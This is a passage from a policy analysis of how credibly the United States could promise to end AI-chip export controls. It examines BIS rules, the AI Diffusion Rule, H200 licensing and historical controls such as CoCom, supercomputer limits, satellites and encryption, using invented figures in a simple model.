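For H200-class chips, the published texts already require such a review, which Mast modelled on the rules for arms sales. BIS would send the licence application to two committees at least 30 days before approving it, or at least 60 days before if it sent the application between 10 July and 7 September. Under the June text, BIS could not issue the licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, so Congress would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution and override a veto. The April text leaves out the joint resolution, but this makes less difference than it seems to because Congress can pass a law against a sale even if no earlier statute provides for one.

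The history of arms sales suggests that formal votes would rarely decide anything. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the comparable law, Khawam reports, and none has ever blocked one. Lawmakers exert their influence earlier, when the State Department shows them a proposed sale in confidence. If a committee's chair or its most senior opposition member objects, the department generally holds the sale back until they agree. This custom has no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored such a hold on $8 billion of arms for Israel.

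Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop around chips under an administration that opposes the act. If it did, one committee leader could also delay a promised lifting of controls by holding up licences for a follower without a public vote, and the president could blame Congress.

The certifications could stop more sales than Congress does. In the April and June texts, BIS must certify that a sale will not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. Read literally, this would rule out almost any large sale to China, since every chip delivered there adds to China's total. An official who wanted to approve a sale could argue that China would otherwise install its own chips, or that the American total was growing faster. Because the wording allows either conclusion, the certification would give a government lawful grounds to refuse a sale but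 would be only a modest obstacle if it wanted to approve one. The version Banks's office described in July uses different criteria, including whether the exports would reduce American supply or help unauthorised users get remote access.

Both published texts would also cancel existing licences to sell H200-class chips to China as soon as the act took effect. If a follower received its promised relief as licences, any year's defence bill could cancel them in the same way, and its buyers would probably have no claim to compensation without a contract like those in *Winstar*.

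## Executive discretion and the AI Diffusion Rule

Unless Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, the executive will keep making almost every decision about chip exports. A president who promised a sunset today would probably write it into a BIS rule, because that needs no vote in Congress. In January 2025 the Biden administration used such a rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, to tell most countries how many advanced chips they could expect over three years. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later.

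### What the 2018 act leaves to the executive

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries this out by deciding which products need a licence, for which countries, and which applications to approve.

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before it takes effect, but the act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from these steps. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China, took effect the day it was published. BIS often issues interim final rules, putting them into effect first and inviting comments afterwards. The president must tell two congressional committees about changes in advance, but they have no veto.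 Since the act also removes most court review, hardly anyone outside the executive can delay a rule, whether it tightens or loosens controls.

BIS can also act without issuing a rule, by notifying a single company that a product now needs a licence. In August 2022 such notices stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, about six weeks before BIS published a rule for all exporters. The public learned of this because Nvidia had to tell its investors. Voters would rarely notice a restriction that a government kept in force through private notices, unless the companies had reason to make it public.

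The act even encourages BIS to revise its controls. It calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" but also flexible, and for constant evaluation of how controls affect American leadership in technology. An official who broke a sunset promise could truthfully say that the law required BIS to keep the matter under review.

### What the rule offered the middle tier

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. Lawyers and journalists grouped countries into three tiers based on how the rule treated them.

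| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan | No licence for companies from these countries that certified they would follow the rules |
| 2 | Most other countries | Limited quantities, with ways to obtain more |
| 3 | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Almost none, as before |

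BIS set the middle tier's limits in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip.

| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
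| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 combined | 49,000 |
| Approved national data-centre company | 633 million per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 317,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume that it should approve licences until a country reached its limit of 790 million, and would refuse them after that, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Small orders and approved data centres did not count towards the limit. To win approval, a data-centre company had to accept security conditions and a review by several government departments. Cloud companies from the top tier could also build in the middle tier, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one country there. A government could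 raise its country's limit by reaching an understanding with Washington, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The rule also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Only companies from top-tier countries could store these weights in middle-tier countries, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted published weights, as well as unpublished weights of models weaker than the best model with published weights. People in middle-tier countries could still use the most advanced closed models over the internet. But the rule could also apply to weights that a foreign developer had produced itself on chips made with American technology.

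The AI Diffusion Rule, if read as a promise to middle-tier governments, promised a quantity of chips for three years, but nothing in it would have removed the licence requirement in 2028. BIS said it had fixed the limits up to 2027 to give industry predictability. It set none for later years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry, and planned to review the limits annually with three other departments.

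BIS also designed the rule to keep the middle tier behind. It set the limits for approved companies so that their clusters would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it thought the most advanced models would need. Those limits grew eightfold over the three years, while the total for ordinary licences stayed at 49,000 H100s. That total would have shrunk relative to the largest clusters as they expanded.

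One agency made the promise a week before the administration left office. No foreign government had signed it, and Congress had not voted on it. The middle-tier countries had not agreed to the restriction in return for chips, so the rule was a weaker commitment than a negotiated sunset would be. Companies that spent money to meet the security conditions in early 2025 probably had no claim to compensation when the programme ended.

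### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the bureau, told his staff not to enforce the rule. Seven Republican senators had asked for its withdrawal in April.

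The announcement coincided with Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where he presented a partnership to build an AI campus that would reportedly use hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025). That is several times what the Diffusion Rule's ordinary licences would have allowed the country, although approved data-centre companies could have brought in more.

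The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would publish a formal repeal and a replacement, but gave no dates. Until it did, the regulations remained unchanged, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out to exporters. In late August 2026 they still included instructions for licence applicants if a country had a "per-country TPP allocation". The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the 2025 press release. It removed the chip limits, the approval programme for data centres and the control on model weights, which the press release had not mentioned.

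For those 18 months, the restriction remained law, although the administration had announced in a press release that exporters could ignore it. The administration could have revived it by instructing its enforcement staff to apply it again, without publishing any rule. A follower that had started receiving chips might think a promised sunset had taken place when officials had only stopped enforcing the restriction. The follower should therefore insist that the leading state repeal the text.

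The reversal is weak evidence on whether voters punish broken promises, because it gave the middle tier more chips than the rule had offered. The 18 partners had the most reason to complain, since they lost their advantage over everyone else. But the reversal shows how easily a new president can discard a three-year plan that his predecessor made by rule. If the Diffusion Rule had contained a sunset that the middle tier was counting on, the new administration could have cancelled it in the same press release.

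### The H20 and the H200

Trump's own policy on selling Nvidia chips to China changed several times in a year. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below the limits that BIS set in 2023. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence, and that this requirement would apply "for the indefinite future". Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the company said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

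| Date | Decision | Form it took |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence for China | Notice to Nvidia |
| July 2025 | The government will grant H20 licences | Assurance to Nvidia |
| August 2025 | Nvidia will pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China | Arrangement that Trump described to reporters |
| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the United States | Social media post by Trump |
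| January 2026 | BIS will consider H200 licences case by case | Published rule |
| May 2026 | BIS grants H200 licences | Individual licences |

Only one of these six decisions was a published rule. The 2018 act bars fees for licence applications, so the government collected its 25 per cent through a tariff. The January rule required an American laboratory to test the chips before they went to China, and Trump imposed the tariff on such chips as they entered the United States.

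Under the January rule, an exporter could apply for a licence only if it certified that the sale would not delay orders from American customers and that shipments of the product to China would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. An exporter that met every condition still had no right to a licence, since BIS described its policy as discretionary. The rule covered only exports to buyers in China and Macau, so BIS would still presume that it should refuse a licence for exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example.

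Few sales followed. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest and that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia was lobbying against new controls, so it had a reason to play down the sales, but its revenue figures are harder to distort than its opinions. By the time the licences came, Nvidia had a much stronger chip in Blackwell and the Chinese government had been pressing companies to buy domestic products, so a sunset this late gives followers very little.

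The reactions in Washington bear on *a*, the punishment voters would inflict for a broken pledge. In September 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of being the first president to negotiate away export controls to China. The White House replied that Trump had introduced the strictest export controls in modern history. Neither suggested that the United States owed China or anyone else access to chips. With both parties competing to look strict, a president would expect more trouble from ending a control on time than from extending it.

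Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An official could use the same argument to justify restoring a control, because a new use for an old chip is also a change in technology.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS issued its replacement for the Diffusion Rule, a rule on remote access meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not import. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Reports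 that BIS had ignored such smuggling had also put pressure on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The rule's licence requirement covers chips for any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries, counting linked data centres as one. BIS presumes that an exporter knows it is supplying such a data centre if its operator won't say who the customers are, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

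The rule goes further than BIS once thought its powers allowed. BIS had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services, apparently because it believed the law had to change first. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore calls the rule an apparent expansion of BIS's powers under the 2018 act. Followers can't rely on what an agency says about the limits of its own power, because the agency can change that position too.

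BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this announcement as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A follower that had obtained a promise from friendly Commerce Department officials could find that other departments controlled the outcome.

The rule can also reach chips that are already abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A foreign data centre needs permission from BIS to start using them to serve restricted customers above the threshold, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to obtain a licence. This weakens the protection a follower might expect from stockpiling chips before a president withdrew from a treaty. The follower would keep the chips, but the leading state could still restrict whom the follower served with them,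 and could punish the follower's companies by cutting off later supplies.

Access for the five countries that now need licences has changed repeatedly since 2024. Malaysia is an example.

| Period | What an exporter needed to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| Until January 2025 | No licence, unless the buyer's parent company was from a restricted country |
| From May 2025, under the Diffusion Rule as written | A licence, with approval likely until the country reached its limit |
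| May 2025 to November 2026, in practice | No licence for most buyers |
| Since 19 November 2026 | A licence, unless the buyer is an American company that reports monthly |

Jenner & Block had warned companies not to assume that the repeal would loosen controls overall, and had listed targeted controls on Southeast Asia among the possible replacements. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS called its limits on large clusters "a logical extension" of earlier controls, and it used the same phrase for the control on data centres in the rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule. Phrases like that make it hard for a follower to prove that a replacement breaks a promise.

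The UAE's access to advanced chips now depends on a list of approved organisations. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved the UAE's government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive these chips without a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule then imposed a new licence requirement on the country, with an exception for deals that involve only pre-approved organisations. BIS could lift a control for a follower in this way and later remove its companies from the list one at a time, without any single removal looking like the end of the promise.

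### How long a promise a rule can carry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does keep some promises that have end dates. In September 2025 it extended export controls to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS (2025) suspended this Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension". The suspension lasted the full year, and Washington then extended it. But the promise covered only one year, the president who made it was still in office, and China could have responded to a breach by cutting off minerals. Few followers of a leading AI power will have all three advantages.

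The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also moved a date in its rule on chip factories, which had used 13 April 2026 as a cut-off in its criteria for trusted chip designers. A new rule, due for publication on 9 April, four days before the cut-off, replaced that date with a 31 December deadline. Companies that were not ready probably welcomed the change. A promised sunset would be just as easy to move at the last minute.

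An end date in a rule still gives a follower some assurance. If a licence requirement is set to end on 1 January 2035, it ends then unless BIS publishes a new rule, so a government that wants to keep it has to act in public, where exporters will notice. But this adds little to l, because BIS can publish the new rule the day before, without taking comments.

In the invented 12-year example, l was 25 for open refusal and 10 for a disguised breach. If the promise is only a BIS rule, openly cancelling it takes no more work than writing another rule, so l is 10 in both cases.

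| Sunset due after | Cost of open refusal if l is 25 | Cost of open refusal if l is 10 | Gain from keeping the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 100 | 85 | 54 |
| 8 years | 77 | 62 | 74 |
| 12 years | 73 | 58 | 101 |

The government would still keep a four-year promise, but after eight years it would now gain even by breaking its promise openly.

These figures leave out the value of a control in bargaining. Jenner & Block expected the administration to use chip restrictions as leverage in trade talks, and Trump has often made threats over technology before meeting Xi. A president who commits to ending a control on a fixed date gives up that leverage in advance. If the chance to trade the control later were worth only 9 more to the government in the example, even the four-year promise would fail, because the government would lose 62 from a disguised breach and gain 63.

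## Export restrictions that outlasted their reasons

BIS can rewrite a chip rule quickly, but export controls often stay in place for years after they stop being useful. Followers therefore have to worry about inertia as well as bad faith, because a government that meant to keep its promise may still leave a restriction in place after the reason for it has gone.

### Why controls persist

Most controls continue until someone ends them, and those under the old export act stayed in force even after it lapsed. Outsiders can rarely force a review because the control list has been exempt from most public comment and court review since 1949, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

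Officials also risk more by lifting a control than by keeping it. In an invented example, lifting a control would bring the country 30 in sales but could lead to a harm of 1,000. The country should lift the control once the chance of that harm falls below 3 per cent. The official who decides would lose 100 if the harm occurred but would get credit worth only 0.5 for the sales, since few people would connect them with his decision, so he will wait until the chance falls below 0.5 per cent. If the chance halves every four years, the control will last about ten years longer than it should. In the inequality, this fear of blame adds to B, the government's gain from keeping the restriction.

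Fixed technical limits also become more restrictive as products improve. A limit written for rare machines starts to cover ordinary ones.

Finally, controls acquire new purposes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The controls grew because civilian and military technology were hard to separate, because Washington used them as a general weapon of foreign policy, and because of domestic politics. In 1976 the Bucy Report, which shaped the Defense Department's thinking, recommended controlling manufacturing know-how as well as products. It even recommended controlling widely used computers, on the grounds that they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. It is hard to name an event that would make a control with such a broad purpose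 unnecessary.

### Computers

In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) reports that in 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, much as the AI Diffusion Rule later sorted them into three. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in these countries without a licence, and up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers.

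Congress soon objected. In 1998 the chairman of a U.S. Senate subcommittee said that the new policy had cut individual licences by almost 90 per cent, and that Congress had acted after learning that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers. A defence act of November 1997 made exporters notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level only six months after sending Congress a written justification, but didn't have to justify leaving it unchanged.

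By October 1999 the law covered some desktop computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, lists single processors from AMD and Motorola that ran at 2,130 and 2,469 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 computers to tier 3 countries, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 had required a licence.

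Presidents raised the limits often, and tried to match them to machines that were about to become common.

| Limit announced | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight-processor Pentium III computer expected in 2000: 12,251 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clusters of ordinary parts: up to about 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Itanium processors: 190,000 |

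The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. If ordinary machines improved at the same pace, a new notification level lost about a quarter of its value to exporters during the six-month wait before it applied. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

Clusters were a bigger problem than the wait. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO called the system ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled computers into a more powerful one. The report showed a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said, however, that clusters were harder to run than to build.

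The computers still had military uses in 1999. The White House acknowledged that computers of every speed did, but said it was raising the limits because it could no longer control machines in that range. Engineers had designed the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer of only 958 MTOPS. GAO thought the White House had exaggerated foreign competition and had not assessed how the sales would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony on an earlier study, found that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries. On this evidence, the White House may have raised the limits too readily.

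Congress was slower than the White House to abandon the whole system of computer controls. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending them but had to keep them because of the 1997 act. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207. By then the controls affected little trade. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, while licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to about $35 million in that fiscal year. Few members therefore had a reason to spend effort on repeal. The 1997 provisions were still in the U.S. Code in September 2026, although that doesn't show that officials still apply them.

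Followers would be better off with a limit tied to whatever chip is on general sale in the leading state than with a fixed limit like the one in the AI Overwatch Act, because the tied limit would rise without a decision by Congress or BIS.

### Commercial satellites

The State Department has regulated commercial satellites as weapons for most of the time since 1976, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 the government moved them to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996. The American companies Loral and Hughes allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the causes, and members of Congress feared that this help would improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 Congress returned satellites to the ITAR munitions list and took away the president's power to remove them. The change took effect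 on 15 March 1999, according to the *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) of the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS).

By 2012 the Departments of Defense and State, which were responsible for protecting military technology, wanted the law changed. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that most communications satellites, and less capable satellites that photograph the earth, were not critical to national security. These satellites and their parts were the only goods with civilian uses that the law required the government to treat as weapons. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and 4 per cent with conditions, and denied or returned the rest.

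The law had also kept officials focused on the worries of 1998. It made American companies guard a specially made table in Russia after engineers had lifted the satellite off it, but did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers' discussions about adapting a Russian engine for an American rocket, though the departments considered those discussions riskier.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2013, Congress restored the president's power to take satellites off the munitions list. The new rules took effect in November 2014, more than 15 years after the satellites had gone back on the list. Congress kept the embargo on China and a few other countries, so an American company still could not supply even a minor part for a satellite going to China.

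Estimates of what these controls cost vary widely. Mowry (2000) reported in a trade magazine column, *A Strangled Industry*, that American companies won 75 per cent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999, but only 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) puts the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue at 63 per cent in 1996–98 and 41 per cent in 2002–05. Companies estimated their lost foreign sales at an average of $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006, and at a total of $988 million to $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. European firms advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts subject to the weapons rules.

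Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes the link between the controls and the lost share. The American share had recovered to 69 per cent by 2013, while the satellites were still on the munitions list. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the sale, so the 63 per cent came largely from satellites that customers had ordered under the earlier weapons rules. The collapse of the dot-com boom also hurt American satellite companies in the early 2000s. By 2013 the main supplier of "ITAR-free" satellites had stopped offering them, after investigators found controlled American parts in its best-selling model.

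Mowry's figures count orders, so delayed revenue does not distort them, but they cover only seven months, and a few large contracts in that time could change the result. The estimates of lost sales come from companies that wanted looser rules. American firms probably lost some business because of the controls, but the fall from 63 to 41 per cent is a poor measure of how much. The licence figures are better evidence that the controls had outlasted their reason, because the government reviewed nearly two thousand sales to friendly countries in a year and stopped almost none.

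### CoCom

The United States and its allies founded CoCom in 1949 to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, and adding or removing an item required unanimity, so any government could block an item's removal. According to *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023), by the 1980s Washington wanted a longer list, while its allies, who now had advanced manufacturers of their own, wanted a shorter one.

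The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, recounts that the members agreed in November 1993 to phase out CoCom and closed it on 31 March 1994. They had hoped to have a successor ready by then, but spent two more years arguing, mainly about Russia's arms sales to Iran. In the meantime, each government continued the old controls at its own discretion. In July 1996, 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose list of civilian goods with military uses grew out of CoCom's.

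Wassenaar has a different purpose. The 1991 Gulf War had revealed how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, and the arrangement was meant to keep arms and sensitive technology from dangerous states anywhere. It names no target, and Russia was a founding member. It is also weaker, because each government makes its own licensing decisions and no other member can block a sale.

CoCom ended fairly quickly because its most powerful member, the United States, wanted it to. The United States had come to believe that the embargo was slowing Russia's shift from arms production to civilian industry and the growth of markets in Russia and China, so B had turned negative. But the controls did not end with the committee, since every member could keep its own. If several leading AI powers restrict chips together, followers should ask each of them to promise to repeal its national rules as well as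 end the joint arrangement.

### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a trade restriction unrelated to technology, lasted even longer. Part of the Trade Act of 1974, it denied normal tariff treatment to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet Union, which was stopping many Jews from leaving. Russia let its citizens emigrate after 1991, and in 1994 President Clinton formally found that it met the amendment's conditions. Congress did not release Russia from the amendment until December 2012.

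The amendment did little economic harm in those 18 years, because Russian goods entered the United States at normal tariffs. Russia resented it, but it hurt few Americans. It began to matter to American exporters in August 2012, when Russia joined the World Trade Organization. They could not count on the concessions Russia had made to join until Congress granted it permanent normal trade relations. Congress did so in a law that also imposed visa bans and asset freezes on Russians involved in the death of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had died in a Moscow jail. These sanctions gave Russia a new grievance. A follower whose sunset depends on Congress could likewise have to accept new conditions to end the old ones.

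### How long the delays lasted

The delay was shortest where a president could act and longest where Congress had to.

| Restriction | When its original reason had weakened | When it ended | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification for computers above 2,000 MTOPS | October 1999, when single processors passed the limit | Early 2000, when the limit rose to 6,500 | The president, with six months' notice |
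| CoCom | December 1991 | March 1994 | All 17 members |
| Satellites as weapons | 2012 at the latest | November 2014 | Congress, then the president |
| Jackson–Vanik for Russia | 1994 at the latest | December 2012 | Congress |

Four well-known cases can't show what usually happens, and people remember the controls that lingered. Other controls ended more or less on time. For example, the Wassenaar members relaxed their controls on general-purpose microprocessors in February 2002, and the United States followed in January 2003, though it kept a licence requirement for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

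A long-lived control may also still serve its purpose. In 1978, when CoCom was almost 30 years old, the director of the Defense Department's export control effort estimated that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. In 2012, Defense and State recommended taking ordinary satellites off the munitions list but keeping military satellites and the most capable observation satellites on it. They also warned that releasing the ordinary ones without any other controls could significantly improve another country's forces. Wassenaar gave CoCom's list a new purpose in response to a discovery in Iraq, not as a pretext for keeping the old embargo.

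Nobody appears to have counted how often controls outlast their reasons, gain a valid new purpose or end on time. A fair count would start with every item on the control list in a given year and follow each to its removal. Researchers would have to decide when each reason had ended, which governments and exporters usually dispute. Some items would fit more than one category. Computers do, because presidents raised the speed limits promptly while the notification law remained law.

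An expiry date on the 1998 satellite law would have returned decisions about satellite controls to the president, rather than ending all the controls. With a five-year term, the president could have begun sorting ordinary satellites from military ones in 2004 instead of 2014. A follower could ask Congress to put such a date on any chip ban it writes into law, so that a willing president could lift the ban without another vote.

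## Companies that gain when restrictions end

By 2003, when the House voted to keep the computer notification law, the law cost exporters so little that they didn't have much reason to fight it. Companies that lose a lot from a restriction have more reason to push the government to end it, and followers might count on that pressure to enforce a promised sunset. In the inequality, m is this pressure, and it has been 20 in every example so far. But some companies gain from a restriction, so m can also be negative.

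### Who enforces a promise at home

In *Why Comply?* (2005), the political scientist Xinyuan Dai argues that an international agreement creates winners and losers inside each country. In Dai's game-theoretic model, whether a government complies depends on how much electoral leverage these groups have and how well informed they are. Dai illustrates this with the European agreements on acid rain. *Compliance mechanisms* (Dai 2007) adds that even when international bodies publish information about breaches, other governments often don't use it to punish anyone, so pressure to comply may have to come from inside the country.

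A group can therefore help to enforce a sunset if it gains when the restriction ends, has votes or money that politicians want, and finds out about a breach. Chip exporters have money, and a company is the first to know when BIS refuses its licence. But they have few votes, and they may prefer to complain in private because they need BIS to approve their other sales.

Elections don't necessarily help either. They make politicians more responsive to whichever group has more votes and better information, and that group may want the promise broken. Simmons found in 2000 that democracies were less likely than other states to comply with the IMF's Article VIII, because of popular pressure.

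Which companies would want an AI sunset depends on the kind of restriction.

| Group in the leading state | If a chip export control ends late | If a cap on AI training ends late |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Lose foreign sales | Lose sales to AI developers |
| Cloud companies | Lose foreign customers, but find chips easier to get | Lose customers for large training runs |
| Developers of the most advanced AI | May gain, because foreign rivals stay short of chips | Lose, if they want to train larger models |
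| Other buyers short of chips | Gain | May gain, because developers buy fewer chips |

A common cap would give the leading state's AI developers a reason to want the sunset to happen on time, whereas under export controls they might welcome a delay.

### When opponents push back

Duck of Minerva (2013) describes a model by Chaudoin in which groups for and against compliance both respond when an international body announces a breach. The chance of compliance depends on how hard one group pushes relative to the other. In the simplest contest of this kind, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each side adds effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in, which makes effort proportional to what is at stake for each. The chance that the government keeps the promise is then

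p ÷ (p + o)

where p is what keeping it is worth to the companies that want it kept, and o is what breaking it is worth to their opponents. Suppose that o is 100 and that a follower's public complaint raises p by half, because it alerts companies to sales they are missing.

| Companies' stake before the complaint (figures invented) | Chance the promise is kept, before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
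| 10 | 9% | 13% | 4 points |
| 100 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 91% | 94% | 3 points |

The complaint helps most when the two sides are evenly matched. When the companies' stake is only 10, the complaint also leads their opponents to put in over a third more effort, which cancels part of the benefit.

Chaudoin again uses the example of Kenya, where two of the politicians the International Criminal Court was pursuing won the 2013 election together. One of them, Uhuru Kenyatta, seems to have lost votes over the case only in regions where his support had been moderate.

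A reader commenting on the post objected that groups defending a restriction usually lobby at full strength already, while exporters have barely begun, so an agreement should mostly strengthen the exporters. The post's author replied that nobody fights hard for a policy that nobody is challenging. The history of chip controls supports this reply, because American supporters of the controls pushed for much stricter laws once Nvidia started selling better chips to China.

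Followers can also choose when to complain. Chaudoin (2014), in *Audience Features and the Strategic Timing of Trade Disputes*, asks why members of the World Trade Organization often wait months or years before objecting to illegal trade barriers. His theory starts from the fact that the domestic audience for a complaint varies in strength and in what it wants. If a sunset fell due during a scandal over chip smuggling, a follower might do better to delay its complaint, although the restriction would stay in force while it waited.

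### The software industry and encryption

In the 1990s, American software companies got rid of most of an export control that nobody had promised to end. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until 1996, the US government classed encryption as a munition and usually refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how Microsoft, Apple and Lotus often had to weaken or remove the encryption in products for foreign customers.

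The industry argued that the controls reduced its sales and protected nobody. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 forecast that American business would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That range is so wide that the forecast is little more than a guess, and Kehl and colleagues wrote for an institute that campaigns for strong encryption. There is better evidence that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. A software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, compared with 133 American ones. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing such products in nearly 70 countries. The foreign supply reduced B, the government's gain from keeping the control, just as the growth of the internet was raising m.

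The government wanted key escrow, a system in which agencies or, in later versions, approved companies would hold copies of users' keys and give them to police who had a court order. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building a version of this system. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. But licences would last only six months, and a company could lose its licence if it made no progress.

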